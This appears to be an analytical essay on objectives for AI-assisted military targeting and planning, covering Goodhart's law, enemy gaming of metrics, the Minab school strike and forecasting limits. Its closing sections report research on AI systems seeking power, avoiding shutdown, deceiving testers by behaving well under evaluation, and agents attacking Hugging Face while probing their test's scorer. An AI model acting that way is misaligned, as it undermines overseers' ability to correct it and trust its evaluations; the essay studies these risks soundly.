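Tactical action can help a government win a war. In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Patrick Johnston studied 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns. Governments may choose to target leaders when a war is already going well or badly, which would distort a comparison with campaigns where they did not try. Johnston therefore compared successful attempts with failed ones, reasoning that luck often makes the difference. After a success, campaigns were more likely to end soon and the government was more likely to win. Insurgent attacks also tended to fall.

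This is the best evidence for striking the house in the invented town, but it is not conclusive. The leaders Johnston studied were at the top of their organisations, while the militia's commander in the town is one of several. A capable army may also be more likely both to hit its target and to win even without doing so. Max Abrahms and Jochen Mierau found in *Leadership Matters* (2017) that after successful strikes on leaders, militant groups in the regions they studied directed more of their violence at civilians. This is consistent with the fear that a younger and more violent successor would take over.

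Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) compares Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not. Lyall argues that the pattern of shelling was close to random. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by about 24 per cent relative to the others, which contradicts the claim that harming civilians always produces more attacks. The finding does not show that shelling won anyone over, since frightened or displaced people also launch fewer attacks. Deliberately indiscriminate fire is also unlawful, whatever its effect on attacks.

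Insurgent attacks rose after civilian harm in Afghanistan and in parts of Iraq, but fell after shelling in Chechnya. An objective that used the same fixed penalty for a strike's political consequences in every war would therefore be wrong in some of them. Designers need local evidence even to determine whether a strike is likely to increase or reduce later attacks.

### Goodhart's law

Body counts are a standard illustration of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. In its popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls them regressional, extremal, causal and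 adversarial.

**Regressional** Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus some error, because the option with the highest score tends to have an error that inflates it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes this as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of a score's excess over the mean is error. A strike that scores 4 points above the mean is worth about 2 points above it. The ranking is still useful, and a planner can correct for the exaggeration by shrinking the scores towards the mean.

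This reassuring result depends on large errors being very rare. The paper shows that if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. This happens because the very highest scores come almost entirely from error, while options just above the cut-off have some real merit. A target database with a few grossly wrong entries could behave this way, so that searching it harder for valuable targets would turn up more of the mistakes.

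In the **extremal** form, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions, but hard optimisation leads to unusual ones where it may no longer do so. In Hitch's example of the navy in harbour, fewer penetrations normally mean safer shipping, but the number can also reach zero because nothing sails. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the relationship between proxy and goal can change abruptly.

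In the **causal** case, the proxy and the goal move together because something else drives both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how language models exploit the scores they learn from, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers are often long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. In the invented town, open shops may be a sign of safety, but soldiers who forced shopkeepers to open would improve the figure without making the town safer.

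In the **adversarial** case, someone games the proxy on purpose. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversaries who try to manipulate the chosen measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the term to the trained system and says its own experiments were unlikely to capture the effect because the models of 2022 were too weak. How a learning system exploits its reward is a matter of training method, but in war the enemy also has good reason to find out what the other side measures.

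An enemy can influence a measure of success by controlling the events it counts. In 1967 Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, argued that the communists started most of the fighting in Vietnam and could therefore regulate their own losses. If so, the body count partly measured how much they chose to fight, and a fall could mean that they were weakening or only resting.

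Deception is easier still. In the Kosovo war of 1999, Serbian forces set out decoy tanks for NATO aircraft to bomb. NATO's review put the number of tanks hit at 93, but *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (*Newsweek*, 2000) reported that an unpublished US Air Force study had confirmed only 14. The true figure is still disputed. Decoys could raise the count of reported hits without any tank being lost, because a pilot who destroyed one had good reason to report a tank.

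Hiding targets lowers the number that a system detects. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Developers can retrain a detector on camouflaged vehicles, but the enemy can then change the camouflage. The measure's error depends on what the enemy has learned, so its past accuracy is a poor guide to its future accuracy.

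The most dangerous way to manipulate the system is to supply targets that meet its criteria. Suppose the militia works out that the army strikes any house with a commander in it. It could then promote expendable men and lodge them next door to respected families. Each strike is worth +10, as in the earlier example, if the score omits the townspeople and the allies, but −8 if it counts all 36 months of the town's anger in full. Assuming that the effects add up, after five such strikes the system would have recorded 50 points of success while the state was 40 points worse off. The record would contain no evidence against further strikes, and more data of the same kind would increase the system's confidence in them.

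The army can keep its criteria secret, and this is one legitimate reason for the Pentagon to withhold the recommender's weights. But secrecy only slows the militia, which can infer the criteria by watching which houses are hit. It also keeps out independent analysts who might notice the trap. Auditing a random sample of strikes some weeks later, using a measure the system does not optimise, would be harder to game. A broader measure also helps, although an enemy can manipulate a count of later attacks too, for instance by staying quiet until a review is over.

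### Targets per hour

In the past few years, the number of targets a headquarters can process in a given time has become a prominent measure. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one either choosing or dismissing a potential target. Because dismissals count, a system judged this way gets credit for ruling a building out.

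Public accounts of the war with Iran mostly give the number of targets hit. American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Military Times, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Maven generated hundreds of the coordinates and that Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven at the time, ranked targets by "strategic importance". The article does not explain what counted as important or who decided. The ranking may have reflected a strategic objective, which other accounts of the system do not mention, or only each military site's value to the enemy, which would leave out political consequences.

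Speed has military value. A missile launcher that moves every hour can be hit at each location for only an hour, and hitting many sites at once can prevent retaliation. But a strike on the wrong building adds as much to a count of targets hit as a strike on the right one. If 1 per cent of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets are wrong, a force that hits them all makes ten such mistakes and still records 1,000 hits. Checking the list at half an hour per target would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working without a break for 24 hours, and none of this work would raise the count.

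In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan argues that people have less room for real deliberation when they associate success with the speed and scale of targeting. Her essay makes an argument about incentives and offers no measurements. The pace of the campaign is well documented, but no published document has shown that Central Command, which ran the campaign, formally rated its staff by targets per day.

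### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Later accounts differ somewhat, and a Bloomberg report in September put the number of children killed at 123. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the compound. A wall went up between the two at some point from 2013 to 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website.

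Suspicion fell on AI almost at once, and more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor in March that people were to blame for giving the system outdated data. Sources briefed on the early findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated material from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

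The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation, so the fullest account is the Bloomberg report, which relies on officials involved in the investigation. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises that report, satellite images had shown the site's change of use for almost a decade. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

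Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports the officials' other explanations. The administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and the military had cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians. Some Central Command personnel also relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

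So the officials assign AI a part in the failure, because people trusted it to make a check it may never have been designed to make. The New Indian Express points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Nor do these accounts show that Maven proposed this target or that Claude ranked it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept the final decision on what to strike and when.

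A longer time horizon would not have saved the school, because a planner optimising for Iranian opinion in 2030 would have relied on the same database entry, which identified the school as a military building. Even a heavy penalty for killing children would not have changed the score, because the record showed no children there. The objective could have mattered earlier, by influencing how much time and how many people the force devoted to checking its records. Someone who judged staff by how many valid targets they confirmed and how many bad ones they removed would have had a reason to fund that work and a link between the analyst's system and the targeting database.

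A source told Bloomberg that after the strike Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and look for anything that should disqualify them. If these tools had existed in February, they could not have used the analyst's observations from 2019 unless somebody had connected the tools to the system that held those observations.

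## Can the long-term consequences of military action be predicted?

An objective that counts three years of consequences is only as reliable as the estimate of those consequences. It requires an estimate of what an action would change, which is different from a forecast of what will happen. A forecast might be that bombings around the invented town will double by next summer. The effect of a strike is the difference between the number of bombings next summer if the officer strikes and the number if the officer waits. If bombings would double either way, the forecast is accurate but gives no reason to prefer one option.

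PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, publishes forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. Håvard Hegre, who works on them, calls them best-estimate scenarios and adds that diplomacy, humanitarian action or outside intervention can change a conflict's course. Such forecasts do not estimate the effect of any one of these.

### Forecasts over decades

Evidence on very long forecasts is scarce because researchers have to wait for the outcomes and many old predictions were too vague to score, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out. The main exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders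 would change through secession, force or negotiation. By 2022 the researchers could score every forecast.

They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table compares people with two simple rules. The "no change" rule gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gives every event the actual frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

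| Question | Years ahead | Experts | Other forecasters | Base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Forecasts were less accurate further into the future, and the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Expertise improved accuracy only on the nuclear questions. The border questions are closer to what a war planner wants to know. On those, experts gave an average probability of only 37 per cent to changes that happened within 25 years, and 14 per cent to changes that did not.

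Forecasters could still tell more likely events from less likely ones. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports how often they gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear questions 25 years ahead. On border questions, forecasters scored 0.86 at five years and at least 0.75 at every time horizon.

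Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results. They had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, the samples were small, and people spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries changed their nuclear status. None of the questions were about the consequences of a particular action.

### Forecasts of deaths in war

Forecasts of violence cover shorter periods but are based on far more data. Researchers at PRIO and Uppsala University run VIEWS, an early-warning system that predicts monthly deaths in armed conflict up to 36 months ahead. It produces forecasts for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 kilometres across.

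In the VIEWS prediction challenge, 13 teams forecast deaths for July 2024 to June 2025 from data that ended in April 2024. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules and tests some simple benchmarks on earlier years. The main score, the CRPS, compares a whole predicted distribution with the actual number of deaths, and lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the size of the error, so a forecast of zero everywhere scores the average number of deaths per country per month.

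| Benchmark, by country | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero deaths everywhere | 23.02 | 120.97 | 53.54 | 56.84 |
| The last known month repeats | 9.48 | 131.02 | 678.96 | 158.16 |
| The country's own last 12 months | 9.15 | 124.00 | 50.36 | 49.36 |
| Random months from any country over 20 years | 22.46 | 120.25 | 52.72 | 56.17 |

In 2019, a quiet year, recent history predicted deaths well. In 2022, with the war in Ukraine, forecasts based on a country's own last 12 months did slightly worse than forecasting no deaths at all. Repeating the last known month's death toll failed badly in 2023, because that month was October 2022, when tolls were, as the scores imply, more than ten times the average for the following year.

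Sophisticated models have had trouble beating these rules. In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, a model that always predicted no change beat most of the entries on common measures. In the newer challenge, PRIO reported that the benchmark built on the last 12 months was still leading in February 2025, both for countries and for the smaller squares. Much of the reason is that levels of violence tend to persist. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a newer model, counts 57,166 deaths in Ukraine and 17,427 in Israel and Palestine between August 2024 and July 2025, and both wars had begun before that period. Of all monthly country records, 87 per cent show no deaths. A forecaster can therefore score well by predicting that current wars and peace will continue, even though a strike matters most politically when it starts or ends a war.

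These scores pool forecasts from 3 to 14 months ahead, so they do not show how quickly accuracy declines within a year. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which compares another model with VIEWS, uses a six-month horizon on the grounds that 12 months probably exceeds the limit of reliable dynamic prediction. Although the paper did not measure that limit, its reasoning suggests caution about using month-by-month forecasts of violence for the third year of a campaign.

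A planner may also need more than an average. An expected 1.2 deaths a month can mean about one killing every month or a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths. If a massacre would end the talks and a few isolated killings would not, the two cases need different scores. Hegre and colleagues asked teams for probability distributions partly because the most likely outcome before an outbreak is usually no violence.

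### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have caught up with skilled people at forecasting faster than many forecasters expected. Early in the year, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professional forecasters above AI models and projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

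The cup's questions had to resolve by September, so this summer contest tested forecasts over only weeks or a few months. Tournament rankings are also a rough measure of skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an article in Telling the Future, compares such results to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. The article adds that the systems sometimes misapply probability or rely too heavily on their own reasoning.

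AI systems that only match the best human forecasters may still extend how far ahead predictions are useful. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters, the people with the best records, could separate events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI systems over five or ten years.

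A planner would have to ask a conditional question, such as how many bombings to expect if the officer strikes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The people interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the best human forecasters on such questions.

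### Why effects are harder to estimate

Even a correct answer to a conditional question can be bad advice. Suppose an army has records for 200 towns, half tense and half calm. Commanders strike mostly in tense towns, where they expect trouble. The table shows the number of towns in each group and the average number of attacks per town the following month.

| | Struck | Not struck |
|---|---|---|
| Tense towns | 80 towns, 8 attacks | 20 towns, 10 attacks |
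| Calm towns | 20 towns, 1 attack | 80 towns, 2 attacks |
| All towns | 6.6 attacks | 3.6 attacks |

If tension is the only relevant difference between the towns, strikes prevented attacks in both tense and calm towns. Yet overall, the towns that commanders struck had nearly twice as many attacks as the others. A system trained on the bottom row would correctly forecast more violence in struck towns, as long as commanders kept choosing targets the same way. But a planner that treated this difference as the effect of a strike would advise against strikes that work. Conversely, if commanders struck mainly where the militia was already falling apart, useless strikes would look successful.

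Comparing tense towns only with other tense towns solves the problem here, but it requires a record of which towns were tense. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could handle many such factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for software. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method can't adjust for unrecorded information the commander had, such as an informant's warning. It also gives a wrong estimate if analysts hold constant something the strike changes. If they compare only towns where talks continued, for example, the estimate omits any effect the strike had by causing talks to collapse.

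The small number of wars also limits what researchers can learn. Suppose a policy raises a government's chance of winning an insurgency from 40 to 50 per cent. By the usual sample-size formula, researchers would need about 385 wars with the policy and 385 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Johnston's study of attacks on insurgent leaders covered only 90 campaigns. Accidents that come close to random assignment are also rare. Dell and Querubin found one in Vietnam, in the rounding of hamlet scores.

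It is also impossible to observe the same town both with and without the strike. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this problem with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which gives them the decision's true effect in the game to compare with an AI's estimate. This may show how much less accurate AI systems are on causal questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers could do the same with a military simulator, but the effects they measured would be those its programmers built in.

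Estimates from past strikes can also be wrong because the enemy adapts. Such estimates reflect how a militia behaved under the old policy, and a militia that can game a measure of success can also change its behavior when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who raised it about economic policy in 1976.

### Errors that grow with the horizon

Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each month correctly, independent of the other months. Its chance of getting every month right is 86 per cent over 3 months, 54 per cent over 12 and 16 per cent over 36. Real errors are not independent. Missing a change of government in month two can spoil every later prediction, while a short burst of violence that the model missed may fade without affecting the forecast for the following year.

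A planner whose model goes wrong in this way can sometimes do better by looking less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) analyses a program that estimates from data how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, then works out the best plan for that estimated model. The researchers let the program plan over a shorter horizon, but judge the plan in the true world over the full horizon.

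Write H for the effective horizon that really matters and h for the one the program plans with, each equal to 1/(1−γ) for its own discount factor. For rewards between 0 and 1, their result says that with high probability the loss is no more than

(H − h) + 2εh²

ε (epsilon) is the statistical error in the model, which shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The part in brackets is the loss from short-sightedness, and the rest is the loss from relying on a faulty model, which grows with the square of the planning horizon, h. If H is 100 months and ε is 0.01, the total loss is smallest when h is 25. Four times as much data would halve ε and double the best h to 50. This calculation ignores a slight rise in ε with h that the paper includes. The formula is a worst-case limit, so it shows the direction of the trade-off but doesn't give a horizon suitable for a real planner.

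The cause resembles overfitting, in which a statistical model fits random noise in its data. With a longer horizon, more plans could rank best under some version of the program's model, so the top-ranked plan is more likely to be there because of an error in that model. In experiments with small, randomly generated problems, Jiang and colleagues found that the best planning horizon lengthened as the program received more data.

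This is a reason to use a shorter horizon when later consequences are poorly understood, even if they matter just as much as earlier ones. In the militia example, however, lowering γ changes the advice from waiting to striking, so a designer who lowered it because the model of the town was poor would end up with more strikes.

Analysts can also judge a new policy directly from records of past decisions, without a model. A standard method, importance sampling, uses the cases in which commanders acted as the new policy would, and gives those cases extra weight to represent the missing ones. If commanders faced one yes-or-no decision a month and chose each option half the time, one record in 8 would match a given new policy over 3 months, one in 4,096 over 12 months, and about one in 69 billion over 36 months. As matching records become rarer, each one gets more weight, so the variance of the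 estimate grows exponentially with the horizon.

The problem is milder when the new policy is close to the old one. If past commanders had agreed with the new policy nine months out of ten, about one record in 44 would match it for the full 36 months. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that avoids the exponential growth by weighting the situations that arise instead of whole sequences of decisions. The method needs a description of each situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next, which an army's records of a town are unlikely to provide.

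### Ranking two options takes less

A planner can usually choose between options without predicting the whole sequence of events. In the officer's case, without discounting, striking is better than waiting if the strike's total harm over three years is less than 10 points, regardless of the month in which each attack occurs. Suppose analysts estimate the harm at 18, with a standard error of 8. The estimate is imprecise, but if the errors follow a bell curve, the analysts can be about 84 per cent confident that waiting is better.

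Some of the uncertainty also cancels when the options are compared, because the election, the harvest and the price of fuel will affect the town whichever option the officer chooses. Suppose the town's future is uncertain by 10 points under either option, and the two futures have a correlation of 0.9 because they share most of their causes. The difference between them is then uncertain by only about 4.5 points. Forecasters who could not predict the state of the town in three years might still rank the options correctly.

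Ignoring distant effects doesn't avoid the need for prediction. Telling the Future observes that every decision contains an implicit forecast. An objective with a 12-month cut-off contains the forecast that the difference between striking and waiting will be exactly zero after month 12. In Tetlock's data, the rule of always predicting "no change" was less accurate than both experts and non-experts at 10 and 25 years. Those were forecasts of events, not effects, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no particular reason to treat zero as the cautious guess.

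A forecast of zero is sometimes hard to improve on. For the small squares in the VIEWS data, forecasting no deaths scored 0.45 on average over six years, where lower is better. A benchmark that drew on the last 12 months in each square and its neighbours also scored 0.45, and repeating the last known month scored 2.15. A bad estimate can therefore be much less accurate than a forecast of zero. Statisticians usually deal with a noisy estimate by shrinking it towards the average of similar cases. If analysts put the harm in this town at 18 points, similar strikes elsewhere did 12 points of harm on average, and the two figures are equally reliable, the combined estimate is 15. Shrinking towards zero makes sense only if such strikes do no net harm on average. The studies from Vietnam and Afghanistan give reason to doubt that, although the Chechen results suggest that strikes aren't similar enough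 to compare just because they were all part of counterinsurgencies.

This reply is weakest for rare disasters. Suppose a wider war counts as a loss of 1,000 points and the strike raises its probability from 1 to 2 per cent. The strike then adds an expected loss of 10 points, enough to cancel the benefit of killing the commander. Analysts would need records of about 2,300 comparable crises with a strike and as many without to detect that rise in probability.

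Expert judgement is hard to check at this level too. Tetlock's forecasters answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 per cent of their answers on nuclear status and borders were zero. The nuclear experts rated nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did, and scored better because none occurred. If one had broken out by 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the others (higher scores are worse). Even with a risk of 5 per cent a year, there is a 28 per cent chance of 25 years without nuclear war, so its absence over that period doesn't show that the experts were right about the risk. A designer who includes such a risk in the objective has to choose its size by judgement, and leaving it out has the same effect as setting it to zero.

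## What dangers come with a long-term objective?

The weight given to a distant disaster can by itself decide what a system recommends, and better forecasts would not settle what that weight should be. Even if the system's forecasts are right on average, a large enough future loss can justify almost any harm now, and people can't check whether a distant goal has been met until it is too late to correct the system. A capable system may also score better if it gathers resources and avoids correction.

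### Preventive war as arithmetic

A state starts a preventive war because it expects a worse war later, usually against a rival that is growing stronger. A pre-emptive strike, by contrast, answers an attack that the state believes is about to come. A long-term objective can lead to preventive war in four steps:

1. Harm counts in proportion to its size, even if it is decades away.
2. Some possible losses, such as a nuclear war, are enormous.
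3. Attacking now would make one of those losses slightly less likely.
4. The system ranks actions by expected score, so it recommends the attack if the expected loss falls by more than the attack costs.

Suppose an attack sets a state back 1,000 points, and the future loss it might prevent is 1,000,000 points. If the attack cuts the chance of that loss by 1 percentage point, it saves 10,000 points on average and leaves the state 9,000 ahead. If it cuts the chance by only 0.05 percentage points, it saves 500 on average and leaves the state 500 worse off. The recommendation changes from attacking to not attacking when the reduction falls below 0.1 percentage points.

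The historical record can't show which of these two estimates is right, because there have been far too few comparable crises. It also doesn't help much that the forecasts are right on average. Suppose a system evaluates 200 possible attacks, none of which would reduce the risk, and its estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. About 32 of the attacks will look worthwhile, and the system will recommend the one of them with the largest error.

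The time horizon matters because discounting gives distant losses less weight. The table shows how large a reduction in risk would justify the attack if the loss were 30 years away.

| Discount factor per year | Weight of the loss | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 per cent | 2.4 percentage points |
| 0.95 | 21 per cent | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 74 per cent | 0.14 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 100 per cent | 0.10 |

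A designer who raises the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.99, perhaps to make the system more responsible, also lowers the threshold for a preventive attack to about one-seventeenth of its previous value.

The United States faced this choice in 1963 and 1964, when officials considered bombing China's nuclear installations before China could test a weapon. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather see a test than start such an attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. No nuclear war with China has followed. One case can't establish that the risk was small, but a system whose objective put a large enough penalty on such a war would have recommended the bombing on almost any estimate of the risk.

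Defenders of long-term objectives can reply that the arithmetic is right but the inputs are wrong. A state that could reliably avoid an expected loss of 10,000 by accepting a loss of 1,000 should do so, and an objective that ignored nuclear war would be worse. The mistake is usually in the third step, which counts the danger that the attack removes but not the chance that it starts the war it was meant to prevent. If the attack lowers the chance of a catastrophe in later years by 1 percentage point but raises the chance this year by the same amount, the state has lost 1,000 without reducing the overall risk. A rival that reasons in the same way may also attack first once it sees the preparations.

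This reply corrects the bias but doesn't supply the missing evidence, because the chance that an attack will start a wider war is as hard to measure as the chance that it will prevent one. Designers could instead cap the points that any loss can count for. With a cap of 10,000, reducing the chance of war by 1 percentage point is worth only 100 points, and the system rejects the attack. However, the system then treats a war with a loss of 10,000 points as no better than one with a loss of 1,000,000. Designers could also forbid preventive attacks whatever their score, which avoids the need for estimates that nobody can check.

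A tactical objective already has a crude cap. If killing a militia commander can never earn more than 10 points, it can't justify 1,000 points of harm that the system counts, though it can still justify any amount of harm that the system leaves out.

### Goals nobody can check in time

People often discover and correct a mistake in a system's objective only after they see the results. If the objective is a stable region in 20 years, they must wait 20 years to see them. By then, a system that makes one recommendation a week will have made about 1,040, and the mistake will have affected all of them. Accurate forecasts don't prevent this, because a system can predict an outcome correctly and still give it the wrong score.

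Early results may not show whether a long-term objective rests on a mistaken belief. Suppose the designers believe that strikes anger a town for a year but calm it within ten, while their critics believe that strikes only anger it. Both groups expect more attacks in the first year, so a rise in attacks gives neither a reason to change its mind, and the strikes continue. By contrast, when Coastal Command set its depth charges to the wrong depth, surviving submarines were evidence against the setting.

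A long-term objective also weakens accountability. Officers often hold a command for only two or three years, so whoever approved the objective will probably have moved on before anyone can judge it. In the meantime, that person can answer any complaint by saying the benefits are still to come.

Other fields manage distant goals, mostly by adding nearer ones. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 sets an emissions target for 2050, but it also requires the government to set a limit for each five-year period, and an independent committee reports to Parliament on progress every year. Before a strike, an army could record what the system predicts for six weeks, six months and two years later, and which results would make the army stop. The most useful predictions are the ones that the designers and their critics disagree about, such as the number of attacks in the second year. In Afghanistan,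 part of the reaction to civilian deaths appeared within six weeks, so the army can make some checks early.

An inquiry can also judge a decision by what people knew when they made it, without waiting for the outcome. It would need the objective, forecasts and weights used at the time. A planner with an explicit score can store all three, whereas a language model can store its prompt and answer, but nobody can directly read the weight it gave to the town's future.

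These remedies reintroduce short-term proxies, either for the system or for the people who watch it. Vietnam's hamlet scores were a regular check on a long-term aim, and the bombing that followed low scores made the villages less secure. It is safer for people to use milestones as occasions to pause and review than to give them to the system as targets.

### Resources and resistance to correction

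Many researchers also fear that a capable system with a distant goal would gather resources and avoid being switched off, even if nobody had asked it to. Their argument has three premises. Money, information and continued operation help with almost any goal. Securing them usually means giving something up now for a later benefit, so they are more useful over a long horizon. And a sufficiently capable planner will find ways to secure them.

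To illustrate the second premise, suppose that taking control of an extra supply route loses a system 5 points immediately, then earns it 0.5 points a month forever. With a monthly discount factor of 0.90, the later gains are worth 4.5 points, less than the initial loss, so the route isn't worth taking. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth 49.5 points, almost ten times the loss. The same calculation would apply to gaining access to more data, or to another year before the system is replaced.

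Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study a machine that always acts in the best possible way for its reward, in a world with a finite number of situations, called states. They define the power of a state as roughly the average score the machine could obtain from there if its goal were picked at random. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a power of one-half, because the machine must take whatever reward is there. A state where the machine can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of two-thirds, because the machine can choose the higher of two random rewards, which is two-thirds on average.

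Turner and colleagues then ask what most goals would lead the machine to do. To define "most", they take any reward function, shuffle which states receive which rewards, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. For example, suppose a machine can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and only one of the four earns a point. In three of the four possible placements of the point, the machine does better by staying on. They prove more generally that if a machine maximises its average reward over an endless future, and could settle in several other states, then most reward functions make it best to avoid a shutdown that it can't reverse.

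The proof has conditions that matter for a military planner:

- **Endless average reward.** The shutdown result applies to a discount factor of, in effect, 1. For lower factors, Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be best, but only in worlds with symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy.
- **Perfect play.** The machine knows the state it is in and never chooses badly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some of the results to machines that fall short of the best score by no more than a set margin, but a planner in a real war might fall much further short.
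- **Equal counting.** Each shuffled version counts once, however unlikely anyone is to choose it. Designers don't pick rewards at random, and they can try to choose one of the minority that favour accepting shutdown.

The claim that a machine with a discount factor near 1 would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture in the paper. Turner also pointed out a gap between the theory and trained systems in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that training with a reward does not generally produce a system that tries to maximise it. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect trouble from very capable planners with very long horizons, but they can't establish how likely it is for any particular system.

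Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, draw a stronger conclusion in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), a short policy article in *Science*. They argue that long-term planning agents in general, meaning systems that choose plans by how well they should serve a goal over a long period, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Tests would probably not reveal this danger in a sufficiently capable agent, because an agent that plans far enough ahead can serve its goal better by behaving well during a test than by misbehaving and losing the chance to act afterwards. They therefore propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

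Much depends on where "capable enough" begins, and that threshold is hard to find by experiment, for the reasons given in the argument about tests. A system pursuing a score can cross limits that people have set. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test's scorer worked, a goal only days away.

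### Does it help that an adviser only advises?

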